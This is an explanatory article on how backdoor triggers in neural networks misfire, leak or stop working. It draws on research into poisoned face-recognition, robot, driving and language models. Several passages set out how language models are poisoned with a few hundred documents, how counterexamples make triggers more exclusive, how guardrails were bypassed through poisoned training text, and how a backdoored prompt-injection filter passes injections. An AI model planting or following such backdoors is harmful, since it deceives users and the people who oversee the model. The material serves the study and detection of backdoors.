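# How backdoor triggers in neural networks fail: accidental activation, discovery and loss of effect

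## What a backdoor trigger is and how it can fail

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network behave normally on almost every input but abnormally on a few that somebody chose beforehand. The feature that marks those inputs is the *trigger*, such as a phrase in a text, an object in a photograph, a pattern of pixels or a date. The abnormal behaviour is the *payload*. Researchers also call such backdoors trojans. In a standard example, an image classifier recognises a stop sign correctly until someone sticks a post-it note on it, and then classifies it as a speed limit sign. The example comes from the documentation of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019.

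The *trigger holder* is whoever plants a trigger and intends to use it. Usually this is an attacker who has slipped harmful data into somebody else's training set, or who passes a tampered model to a buyer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a real-world case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, the language model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The holder may also be the model's rightful owner, who wants a hidden mark to identify stolen copies. Both need the trigger to stay secret, to be the only thing that activates the payload, and to work when they use it.

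### How training plants a conditional rule

Suppose a company trains a language model to sort incoming mail into "deliver" and "block". An attacker adds 200 scam messages to the training data, inserting the sentence "kindly see the amended orchard invoice" into each and labeling them all "deliver". These are *poisoned examples*, which pair the trigger with the payload. The other 20,000 messages, including many scams, are labeled correctly.

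Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce its errors on all the examples together. Only the 200 messages contain the sentence about the invoice, so a network can fit both sets by blocking scams except where that sentence occurs. Becoming more lenient towards scams in general would cause errors on the honest examples. Months later, the attacker sends a scam containing the sentence, and the filter delivers it.

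The rule that the attacker wants is a conditional one. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = q(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x), otherwise

Here q is the target distribution, which gives the probability the holder wants each output to have. The baseline distribution, p₀, gives the probability each output would have had without the poisoning. For the mail filter, q puts nearly all the probability on "deliver".

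The poisoned share of the training data can be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers also planted a trigger during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. There, the data included explicit examples of behaviour with and without the trigger, in equal numbers: harmful questions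 with the trigger and a compliant answer, and harmful questions without the trigger and a refusal.

Real networks only approximate the rule. Training never supplies the test "does x contain T?" It supplies examples on both sides of the line, and the network ends up with some internal signal that separates them. Call this signal g(x) and let it run from 0 to 1. A simplified picture of the poisoned model is then

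p(y | x) = g(x) · q(y | x) + (1 − g(x)) · p₀(y | x)

Training pushes g towards 1 on the poisoned messages and towards 0 on the honest ones. If the training data contain no messages with half the trigger sentence or a paraphrase of it, nothing fixes the value of g on such messages, and it may well be high. The value may also be low on a message that contains T, if the surrounding text is unlike anything in the poisoned examples.

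### What the usual measurements miss

Most papers on backdoors report two numbers. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR, and also high clean accuracy because a drop in accuracy invites inspection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports typical values for both. In its experiments, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before a question made small language models agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. A working backdoor of this kind had an ASR near 1.00 and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

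Neither number covers inputs that resemble the trigger without containing all of it. These need a third measurement, the *false trigger rate*, which is the share of inputs without the full trigger that still produce the payload. Invented results for the mail filter on 1,000 test messages show how much the three measurements can differ.

| Test messages | Number | Result | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
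| Scams with the full trigger sentence | 300 | 297 delivered | ASR: 99% |
| Ordinary mix, no part of the trigger | 500 | 480 sorted correctly | Clean accuracy: 96% |
| Scams with only part of the trigger sentence | 200 | 150 delivered | False trigger rate: 75% |

Any scam that happens to ask its reader to "see the amended invoice" has about a three in four chance of delivery, even though the backdoor looks precise and the filter looks sound in the first two rows. This would barely lower clean accuracy, even if the testers drew their 500 messages from real mail that included such fragments. If four of the 500 were scams with such a fragment and the filter wrongly delivered three, accuracy would fall by 0.6 of a percentage point.

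Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, measured much the same pattern in a real film-review classifier. Their trigger was a long sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema. Clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for an unpoisoned model, and the ASR was 95.97%. But the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" produced the payload 94.41% of the time. The unpoisoned model gave the same label to 6.90% of those reviews by ordinary error, so a false trigger rate needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model.

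Souly and colleagues report the complement of this rate as near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one set of their runs, poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but did not change clean accuracy. Further training on clean data brought near-trigger accuracy back close to 1.

A false trigger rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports rates of 0.3% or less for triggers of two or more words, measured on 5,000 general-purpose queries. A backdoor with a rate that low could still misfire often on near-copies of its trigger.

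### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three goals. Banerjee and Aarne define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information from unauthorised access, integrity as keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability as keeping systems running when people need them. In AI, a defender normally protects the model, its training data and the machines that run it. Banerjee and Aarne class a backdoor as an attack on the model's integrity because someone has altered the model without authorisation.

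The same three words also apply to the trigger if we view it as its holder does, as a secret key to the payload. This grouping is a convenient way to organize the evidence, not a standard taxonomy. A *confidentiality failure* occurs when someone other than the holder learns the trigger. An *integrity failure* occurs when something other than the holder's use of the trigger activates the payload, such as a fragment of the trigger phrase or an innocent user typing the whole phrase by chance. An *availability failure* occurs when the holder presents the trigger and the payload does not activate.

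The false trigger rate measures one part of integrity, and how far the ASR falls below 100% measures availability under test conditions. Neither measures confidentiality. Researchers test that by attempting *trigger recovery*, which means trying to find the planted trigger without being told what it is.

"Integrity" can refer to the model or to the trigger, and the two senses are easy to confuse. A backdoor that fires on the holder's trigger and on nothing else violates the model's integrity but leaves the trigger's integrity intact. "Availability" has the same double meaning. Security researchers call the gibberish payload of Souly and colleagues a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless to the person using it, but this happens only when the trigger works, meaning that the trigger itself is available.

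The closest precursor to this view of triggers comes from work on compilers, the programs that translate source code into code a computer can run. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a doctored compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and inserts its own malicious code whenever it compiles a new compiler. The source code of both programs shows no sign of the attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analysed this attack in terms of triggers and payloads, and called its susceptibility to failure *fragility*. The trigger may fire when the attacker does not want it to, which risks revealing the attack. It may also fail to fire when the attacker wants it to, or the payload may not work.

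Wheeler's fragility thus covers both integrity and availability failures. He treats secrecy separately as "non-discovery", meaning that victims cannot tell that anyone has tampered with the compiler. Keeping a trigger confidential is different, because an auditor may establish that a model has a backdoor without knowing what activates it. The comparison is also loose because someone who writes a malicious compiler can specify the trigger condition in code as exactly as they like, whereas a poisoner supplies examples and has to accept whatever condition the network learns from them.

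Wheeler also warned that fragility helps defenders less than they might hope. An attacker can plant several triggers, so that one still fires when another fails. And a misfire will often look like a mysterious compiler defect, which programmers work around without finding its cause. Misfires are at least as easy to overlook in neural networks, since nobody expects a network to be right every time. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how hard it can be to tell whether a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input contains a trojan or was just badly trained. Such false alarms were a problem for the programme's detectors throughout.

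### Who gains and who loses

The effect of a leaked trigger on other people depends on who finds it. Khilar estimates that someone, such as an auditor, who has recovered one word of a trigger phrase can confirm the backdoor in minutes by trying the obvious completions. The company can then make its customers safer by withdrawing the mail filter or holding back every message that contains the trigger sentence. If a criminal finds it, he gets a working backdoor without having to poison anything, and users now face two people who can get scams past the filter. The original holder is also worse off, because the criminal may use the trigger carelessly and expose it.

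Accidental activation harms people whom nobody targeted. A scammer who has never heard of the orchard invoice trigger gets a message delivered, and the recipient is harmed. For the film-review classifier, Yang and colleagues point to users whose honest reviews would get the wrong label. The backdoor's holder gains nothing from accidental activations, and Yang and colleagues think enough of them would make the backdoor publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne remark that a "trigger-happy" backdoor is easier for a developer to detect during internal evaluations. An accidental activation can therefore serve as a warning to other users, provided that somebody recognises it as more than an ordinary error.

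How often a backdoor is activated by accident depends partly on the choice of trigger. Reese and colleagues found that random words made specific triggers but people were more likely to notice them, while common phrases attracted less attention but also appeared in the text of users who did not intend to trigger anything. Some backdoors also respond to *fuzzy triggers*, which are altered or partial versions of the trigger that still switch on the payload. Tolerating some variation helps a holder who cannot control the exact wording or camera angle, but it reduces *exclusivity*, the degree to which only the planted trigger switches on the payload. An *inherent backdoor* is a similar weakness that nobody planted. The TrojAI researchers found that normally trained models learn false shortcuts, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds, which an attacker can potentially exploit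 like a planted trigger.

When a trigger fails, the intended victim escapes the attack, probably without knowing of the danger. Such failures are rare in freshly poisoned laboratory models. *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of a detection method, reports "non-firing triggers" in no more than 0.3% of triggered queries in its main experiments, where the attacks already had near-perfect ASR. Failure is more likely once other people handle the model or its inputs. A mail gateway may remove the trigger sentence before the filter reads the message. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly reduced the ASR, though the backdoors in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study survived standard safety training. A single failure gives users only limited protection, because the backdoor rule may still be in the weights and the trigger's holder can try again.

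If a model's owner has planted the trigger as a fingerprint, however, and it fails to fire in a stolen copy, the owner loses a piece of evidence and the thief benefits.

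## Face recognition: physical triggers set off by ordinary objects

Early research on image backdoors mostly used digital triggers, such as a block of coloured pixels pasted into an image file. To use one, an attacker has to alter the picture after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. A *physical trigger* is an object that somebody wears, holds or leaves in view, so the attacker doesn't need access to the software. But the object looks different in every photograph, and other people own similar objects.

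Wenger, Passanati and colleagues studied such triggers in face recognition for their 2020 paper, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger object in 535 of the pictures and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

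The attack was meant to make the model identify anyone wearing the trigger as one particular volunteer. The researchers retrained the final layers of three pretrained face-recognition networks (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) to tell the ten volunteers apart. A quarter of the training photographs, roughly 140, were poisoned examples. For each trigger, they repeated the attack with every volunteer in turn as the target and averaged the results. The table gives the ASRs. Chance would give about 10%, because the target is one of ten people.

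| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Clean accuracy stayed at 90% or more for every object except the earrings. The sunglasses and the bandana kept ASRs above 95% in models that distinguished up to 500 people, and the bandana reached 95% on faces cut from newly filmed video. But when the attacker could poison photographs of only 10 of the 75 people, the ASR fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

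### Why the earrings failed

Earrings were a weaker trigger because they hang beside the face, in a part of the image that has little influence on a face recognition network's decisions. Wenger and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced the earring model's decisions and found that facial features dominated whether or not the person wore earrings. Small size was not the cause, since the tattoos were about as small and worked better. When the researchers digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, its ASR in VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck cut their ASRs to 81% and 72%.

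The earrings also caused an integrity failure. DenseNet's clean accuracy fell to 63% when they were the trigger, and Wenger and colleagues found that models with off-face triggers tended to misidentify faces without the trigger as the target. They think a network that cannot make much use of the earrings associates the target with facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs. If so, DenseNet's 85% ASR for earrings is partly due to a bias towards the target that is unrelated to the earrings.

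### Accidental activation by hats and headbands

ASR alone gives an attacker little reason to prefer sunglasses to a bandana. Wenger and colleagues found a difference between the two when they photographed their subjects in 26 other common accessories, including masks, scarves, hats, headbands and jewellery. They tested the models with a bandana or sunglasses backdoor on these photographs and counted how often each accessory activated the payload.

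In the models with a bandana as the trigger, more than half of the accessories had a false trigger rate above 50%. Hats and headbands of several colours were among the worst. In the models with sunglasses as the trigger, the same accessories had an average false trigger rate of 20%. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested on these models activated the backdoor.

The difference between sunglasses and bandanas came from the training data, not from sunglasses being more distinctive. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network had correctly labeled examples of eyewear that did not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people and retrained the models on the remaining seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses had a false trigger rate of 100%, and the average for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

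Wenger and colleagues then deliberately supplied similar examples for the bandana. They photographed their subjects in five other bandanas, labeled the pictures with the wearers' real names and added them to the training data. The false trigger rates on the 26 accessories fell considerably, but some accidental activations remained.

A bandana therefore makes a poor secret trigger. Suppose a company uses one of these models to control a door, and the backdoor's target is an employee with access. A visitor in a headband may get in under that employee's name without knowing about the backdoor. Enough such visits could expose it, and Wenger and colleagues warn that the model's owner could become suspicious even earlier, while training or validating the model. In their view, an attacker needs an object unusual enough to avoid false activations but common enough not to attract attention, which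 is the same dilemma as with trigger phrases.

A defender can also search for the object directly. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a method that computes a raw pattern that can activate the backdoor, then uses it to search a repository of realistic objects. The defender does not need any of the poisoned photographs. With a backdoor like the bandana's, finding a similar object may be enough, because if a headband activates the payload, the defender knows that something is wrong.

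The evidence on accidental activation covers only two triggers and ten people. It is more persuasive than a count of errors alone because retraining without the glasses wearers raised the false trigger rates, and adding harmless bandanas lowered them. The film-review classifier that reacted to fragments of its trigger sentence had a similar weakness.

### Blur, misplacement and partial cover

A physical trigger may also fail when its holder uses it. Wenger and colleagues degraded their test photographs with blur, JPEG compression (the usual way of shrinking image files) and random noise, without changing the models. The ASR stayed high for most triggers. The bandana and the sunglasses, the two largest objects, kept working even when the damage visibly lowered accuracy on clean faces. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR and clean accuracy declined together, so in these tests image damage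 that defeated a trigger usually impaired face recognition too.

The trigger's position matters more. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a published backdoored model that recognised 2,622 people. Its trigger was a semi-transparent square at a fixed place in the image. With the square exactly as in training, the ASR was 89% and the model named only 10% of the faces correctly. They then shifted, rotated, resized and skewed the square, covered parts of it and altered its colours, increasing each change step by step.

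Most changes lowered the ASR steadily, and misplacing or partly covering the square limited the attack most. Shrinking the square reduced the ASR far more than enlarging it. Covering its upper-left or inner part lowered the ASR more than covering the same number of pixels at the lower right or around the edge. A few changes helped the attacker, such as raising the contrast or moving the square towards the centre of the image. Leaving out the final JPEG compression changed the ASR by only about one percentage point. Pasquini and Böhme found that no change imperceptible to a person brought the ASR below 50%, so someone holding the square has some room for error.

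Eight volunteers tested these results physically by holding printed copies of the square up to a webcam. The ASR was similar to the digital version's in the same positions, although the model's confidence was generally lower. However, a frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold the square, whereas an attacker at a real checkpoint would probably have to judge the position by eye.

The model still named the target when the square was completely covered. Its accuracy on clean faces was only 75%, and nearly all its mistakes named the target, so it gave roughly a quarter of the faces the target's name with no trigger present. This was hard to detect from clean accuracy, because poisoning had lowered it by only three percentage points.

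A second model, which estimated age, had a stronger bias. Its payload assigned faces to the 0–2 age group. Pasquini and Böhme measured an ASR below 85% with the trigger in its proper place, and never below 40% even with the trigger absent. The original model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning almost all its errors assigned faces to the target group. Inputs that were difficult for the model could therefore activate the payload without resembling the trigger.

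### Why tolerance leads to false activations

A photograph of a bandana from the left has few pixels in common with one from the right. To give both the same false label, a network has to ignore the angle, folds and lighting and respond to something the two pictures share. Wenger and colleagues encouraged this further by adding copies of the training photographs that were flipped, shifted or rotated by up to 30 degrees, a standard way to enlarge a small training set. The pictures may then share little more than cloth on a person's head, so a headband could also activate the backdoor.

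The conflict is easier to see with a threshold. Suppose the payload appears when the network's internal trigger signal, g(x), exceeds a value t. Then

ASR = P(g(x) > t | the trigger object is in view)

false trigger rate = P(g(x) > t | only a similar object is in view)

Lowering the threshold t makes both the bandana and ordinary headbands more likely to activate the backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that photographs of the bandana produce signals spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, with blurred and side-on pictures at the low end, and that photographs of headbands produce signals spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. If t is 0.5, every bandana photograph activates the backdoor, but so do 60% of the headband photographs. Raising t to 0.8 excludes all the headband photographs, but also 60% of the bandana photographs.

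The holder can avoid this choice only if the two ranges overlap less. Training on photographs of people in ordinary glasses reduced the overlap for the sunglasses trigger, because the network learned to reject most other eyewear while still recognising the planted pair. However, the training data must contain suitable examples, and a poisoner cannot foresee everything that people will wear.

### Driving and robotics since 2025

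The 2020 experiments used portraits and networks that are now old. Physical triggers have since become a common subject in research on driving and robots, where a false activation can make a machine move. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, still describes them as highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The usual remedy is to train with the trigger under more varied conditions. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger for an object detector, a model that locates and names objects in an image, and trains it with the mug at many angles, sizes and positions. Other people's mugs may then also activate the backdoor, unless the model is also trained to distinguish them from the trigger.

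Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) measured the tension most clearly, in *CIS-BA*, because they defined their trigger exactly. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which they defined using the boxes that a detector draws around objects. The top of the person's box had to lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box had to lie within the umbrella's width. The backdoor made the detector either label the person a stop sign or miss the person entirely.

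The researchers filmed people moving umbrellas in and out of this position. Average attack success rates ranged from 95.38% to 97.96%, depending on the detector and the payload. Average false trigger rates on frames that did not meet the conditions ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%, though one detector reached 10.99% in one video. In that video, both the misses and the false activations occurred in frames very close to the limits of the definition. The network had learned only an approximate version of that boundary. The false trigger rates are rough, because all the frames without the trigger add up to less than a minute of film.

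They also leave out the most likely accident, a pedestrian holding up an umbrella because it is raining. This pedestrian meets the definition, and the result would count as a successful attack in the experiment. The arrangement is not rare. Zhao and colleagues found it in 1.5% of the images in a standard training set and only had to change the labels.

A trigger left in the street creates a similar problem. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic sign recognition, points out that it affects every target, so the attacker has little control over when it takes effect. Someone must also come back to remove it, which increases the risk of discovery.

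Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, tested how far better training examples can reduce false activations in simulated household robots. They planted backdoors in vision-language models, which process both images and text, and used the models to control the robots. In one simulator, seeing a kitchen knife was meant to make the robot put the knife on the sofa. In another, seeing a vase was meant to make it drop the vase on the floor. After ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor activated in 7% to 81.3% of test scenarios with no trigger object, depending on the model and the simulator. For instance, the model would write that it saw a knife when there was none.

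Zhan and colleagues then trained two of their three models on pairs of scenes that were identical except for the trigger object. The preferred answer was the malicious action when the object was present and the harmless action when it was absent. The false trigger rate fell to 0% for both models in both simulators, and the ASR rose in every case, in one from 47.6% to 77.9%. They could not apply this training to the third model, GPT-4o, whose false trigger rates were 10% and 19.5%. Knives in unusual places, such as bathrooms and gardens, also activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time.

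So a holder can improve tolerance and exclusivity at the same time. But the zero activation rates come from 100 trigger-free scenarios in each simulator, whereas the headband test used objects chosen for their resemblance to the trigger. Even for ordinary scenes, no activations in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Availability failures also remained, and they accounted for most of the failed attacks in the vase simulator. The backdoor did not activate in these cases, in part because the vase was small or partly hidden.

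The objects that activate a backdoor also need not be the ones a person would consider similar to the trigger. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. In one set of simulated experiments, the trigger was a packet of cookies, and the payload was to pick it up and put it in a particular place. The arm completed the payload in 62.3% of runs with the original packet, and in 56.5% with a packet covered in random visual noise that had not appeared in training. But a packet of a different size from the one used in training usually did not work, even though a person would call it the same object. Adding two more packets, one of them close to the original, reduced the success rate by up to 35.1%.

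Their main results also show that a low attack success rate (ASR) can reflect a failure to complete the payload, even when the trigger works. With a box bearing a toxic warning label as the trigger, one model completed the payload in 97.0% of runs on average and another, OpenVLA, in only 58.4%. OpenVLA attempted the malicious task in more than 90% of runs, so its trigger usually worked, but the arm often mishandled the box.

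These triggers are also things that people own. *TMT* (2026) demonstrates the same attack on a real robot arm instructed to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is in view, the arm instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace. Anyone cooking with eggplant could set this off by accident.

Some recent designs therefore require several conditions at once. *AttackVLA* (2025) pairs a physical object with a phrase in the robot's instructions. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with text triggers that work across languages. It reports an average ASR of 90% and no false positives, though the false-positive result again depends on the choice of test inputs. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), one trigger requires both a particular position of the robot's arm and an object in view, and the training discourages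 activation when only one is present.

An innocent user is less likely to set off a two-part trigger than a one-part trigger, but the trigger's holder needs both parts to work. If each part registers 90% of the time, independently of the other, both register 81% of the time. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports attack success rates between 63% and 71% for two of the more elaborate designs. If one part is a phrase, the text must also reach the model intact.

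## Language models: triggers that fire on partial or ordinary phrases

A network trained to respond to a trigger phrase may instead respond to one word of it, or even part of a word. This can happen because the poisoned examples pair the whole phrase with the payload without showing which part matters. The trigger can therefore be imprecise even though a phrase, unlike a bandana, can be reproduced exactly each time, with no variation in lighting or camera angle.

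### Two words that worked as one

A *composite trigger* has several parts that must all be present, like the robot triggers that combine an object with a phrase. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested the idea on prompts made up of an instruction and a message. In one task, a language model had to choose which of six emotions the message expressed. The payload was the answer "joy", which the model was meant to give only when the instruction contained the word "instantly" and the message contained the word "frankly".

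The researchers tested all seven wrong arrangements of the two words. Each word can be absent, in the instruction or in the message, which makes nine arrangements, but one contains neither word and another is the trigger itself. They also varied the *counterexamples*, which are training examples that contain trigger words in a wrong arrangement but keep their correct labels. The table shows how often LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered "joy" when the poisoned examples equalled 10% of the original training set. An unpoisoned LLaMA-7B made the same mistake in 2% to 3% of the tests with wrong arrangements.

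| Trigger words in the prompt | No counterexamples | Counterexamples for two arrangements | Counterexamples for five arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in instruction, "frankly" in message (the trigger) | 100.00% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| "frankly" alone, in message | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| "frankly" alone, in instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| "instantly" alone, in instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
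| "instantly" alone, in message | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |
| Both in instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both in message | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Both, but swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

Without counterexamples, putting both words in the message activated the backdoor in every test, even with one of them in the wrong place. "Frankly" alone activated it almost as often. With "instantly" alone, "joy" appeared no more often than in the unpoisoned model. So the model had learned to answer "joy" if "frankly" appeared more or less anywhere in the prompt.

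The poisoned examples contained both "frankly" and "instantly", and the honest ones seldom contained either, so at least four rules fitted the training data about equally well. The model could learn to respond to "frankly", to "instantly", to either word, or, as the holder intended, only to both.

The first set of counterexamples showed the model each word alone in its usual part of the prompt. This stopped "frankly" from triggering the backdoor on its own, even in the instruction, where no counterexample had placed it. But both words together in the instruction still produced "joy" in 44.25% of tests, although no training example had put them there together. When Huang and colleagues added counterexamples with both words in the instruction, both in the message, and the two swapped, all seven false trigger rates fell below 2%.

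The number of wrong arrangements grows quickly with the number of trigger words. If each of n words can be absent or stand in any of n parts of the prompt, there are (n + 1)ⁿ − 2 wrong arrangements, which is seven for two words, 62 for three and 623 for four. Some of them need no specific countermeasure, as the table shows, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a prompt into too many parts makes it hard to prevent every false activation.

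Counterexamples can also weaken the trigger. When poisoned examples made up only 1% of the training set, the attack success rate on LLaMA-7B was 99.87% without counterexamples and 28.10% with the full set of counterexamples. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model with little data sometimes overlearns the counterexamples and associates the trigger words with the absence of the payload.

Even when the trigger is known, it is hard to predict without testing the model which of its words will activate the backdoor more often on its own. In the same 1% condition, with the full set of counterexamples, "frankly" alone still activated the backdoor in 16.73% of tests on LLaMA-7B, and "instantly" alone in 0.08%. The 30-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, at 39.38% and 0.55%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, "instantly" activated the backdoor more often, in 17.00% of tests, compared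 with 4.82% for "frankly".

Two-part triggers that combine text with an image have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues paired the word "perhaps" in a question with a red square in the middle of a picture. The square alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone activated it in more than 60% of tests, even with counterexamples in the training data. They suggest that a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a meaningless patch of colour. This is a reason to test each part separately in the robots and driving systems whose triggers combine an object with a phrase.

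### Prompts that people write anyway

In *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined a backdoor triggered by a question anyone might ask a language model: "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" This is a more ordinary trigger than the sentence whose fragments set off the other film-review classifier. The researchers planted the backdoor in BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained to judge film reviews. The poisoned reviews already had the label the attacker wanted, so none was mislabeled.

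The full question had an attack success rate of 99.78%. The rate was 99.01% without the word "following" and 93.86% without "What is". Rewording the question as an instruction, "Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence", still activated the backdoor in 96.60% of tests. The lowest rate among the four variants was 77.52%, compared with 6% to 11% for an unpoisoned model given the same prompts.

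Such a model would misjudge reviews for everyone who phrased the request in the normal way, so the holder could hardly keep this backdoor secret. Xie and colleagues tried counterexamples here too. With up to 5% of the target class poisoned, the average false trigger rate on shortened prompts stayed below 15%. But at poisoning rates of 2% or less, the attack success rate dropped to roughly 20%. They argue that the model learns only a weak link between the question and the target when the labels are correct, and that counterexamples weaken this link further by separating the individual words from the target.

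### One token from a citation

Huang and colleagues knew which mistakes to look for because a two-word trigger has only a few wrong arrangements. A backdoor with a longer trigger phrase could generalise in many ways, which Lelle (2026) tried to map in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. People share these additional weights, called adapters, on public sites, and others combine them with the original model.

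Lelle's adapters turned small language models into security filters that had to recognise prompt injections, texts that try to make a language model abandon its instructions, and label every other prompt benign. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that specify how the internet works. Each poisoned example was an injection that began with this reference and was labelled "benign". In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. With 25 added to the 546 unpoisoned examples, the filter let through every test injection that contained the trigger, and clean accuracy stayed at 96%.

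Lelle expected the adapter to learn a structural pattern, namely a reference to any technical authority followed by a section number. A small set of weights could store such a pattern more compactly than an exact string of eight tokens. To test this, Lelle put 42 prefixes from ten categories in front of the test injections. The table gives the average share of injections that each category got past the filter. Both adapters had the same 25-example poisoning and random seed, but the second used a different original model, Llama 3.2 1B.

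| Category of prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90% |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spaces or punctuation | 98% | 69% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 21% |
| RFCs without a section number | 81% | 22% |
| A section number only | 3% | 23% |
| Other technical authorities, with a section number | 20% | 43% |
| Other technical authorities, without one | 16% | 54% |
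| Legal and regulatory references | 3% | 45% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1% |

The Qwen results contradict the structural hypothesis. "Per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" has the same form as the trigger, but references of this kind activated the backdoor far less often than references to other RFCs, and removing the section number from an RFC reference made little difference. The pattern was clearer in an adapter with 50 poisoned examples. References to other RFCs activated it 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one, while references to other authorities did so 17% and 18% of the time. Lelle therefore dropped the hypothesis and concluded that the adapter responded to "RFC" followed by a number. But the backdoor did spread a little to other authorities, since they activated an unpoisoned adapter in almost none of the tests.

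In Llama, the same training data produced a different rule. References to other RFCs were weaker triggers than references to other authorities, which would not be expected if "RFC" were the decisive word. Lelle then sorted the prefixes by their first letters. In the two adapters with a strong backdoor, prefixes beginning with "per" activated it in 84% to 90% of tests, and all other prefixes in 6% to 10%. One nonsense control phrase, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", activated it in 85% to 90%. Llama's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trigger. The capitalised version of the trigger, which starts with a different token, worked in only 5% to 8% of tests.

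This is a serious integrity failure for a filter, because an attacker who has never heard of RFC 8472 can get an injection through by starting it with a common lower-case word. However, the finding comes from only three poisoned Llama adapters, and in one of them even the exact trigger worked no more than 30% of the time. Lelle cannot explain why the backdoor responds to a rare word in Qwen and a common one in Llama.

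As the backdoor in Qwen became more reliable, it also fired more often on phrases other than its trigger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger activated it in 53% of tests, and other RFC references with a section number did so in 26%. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the adapter first stores something close to the literal phrase, then moves to the shorter rule as evidence for it accumulates, although nobody has confirmed this. Adding poisoned examples does not correct the mistake, because they all contain "RFC" and therefore fit both the shorter rule and the intended one.

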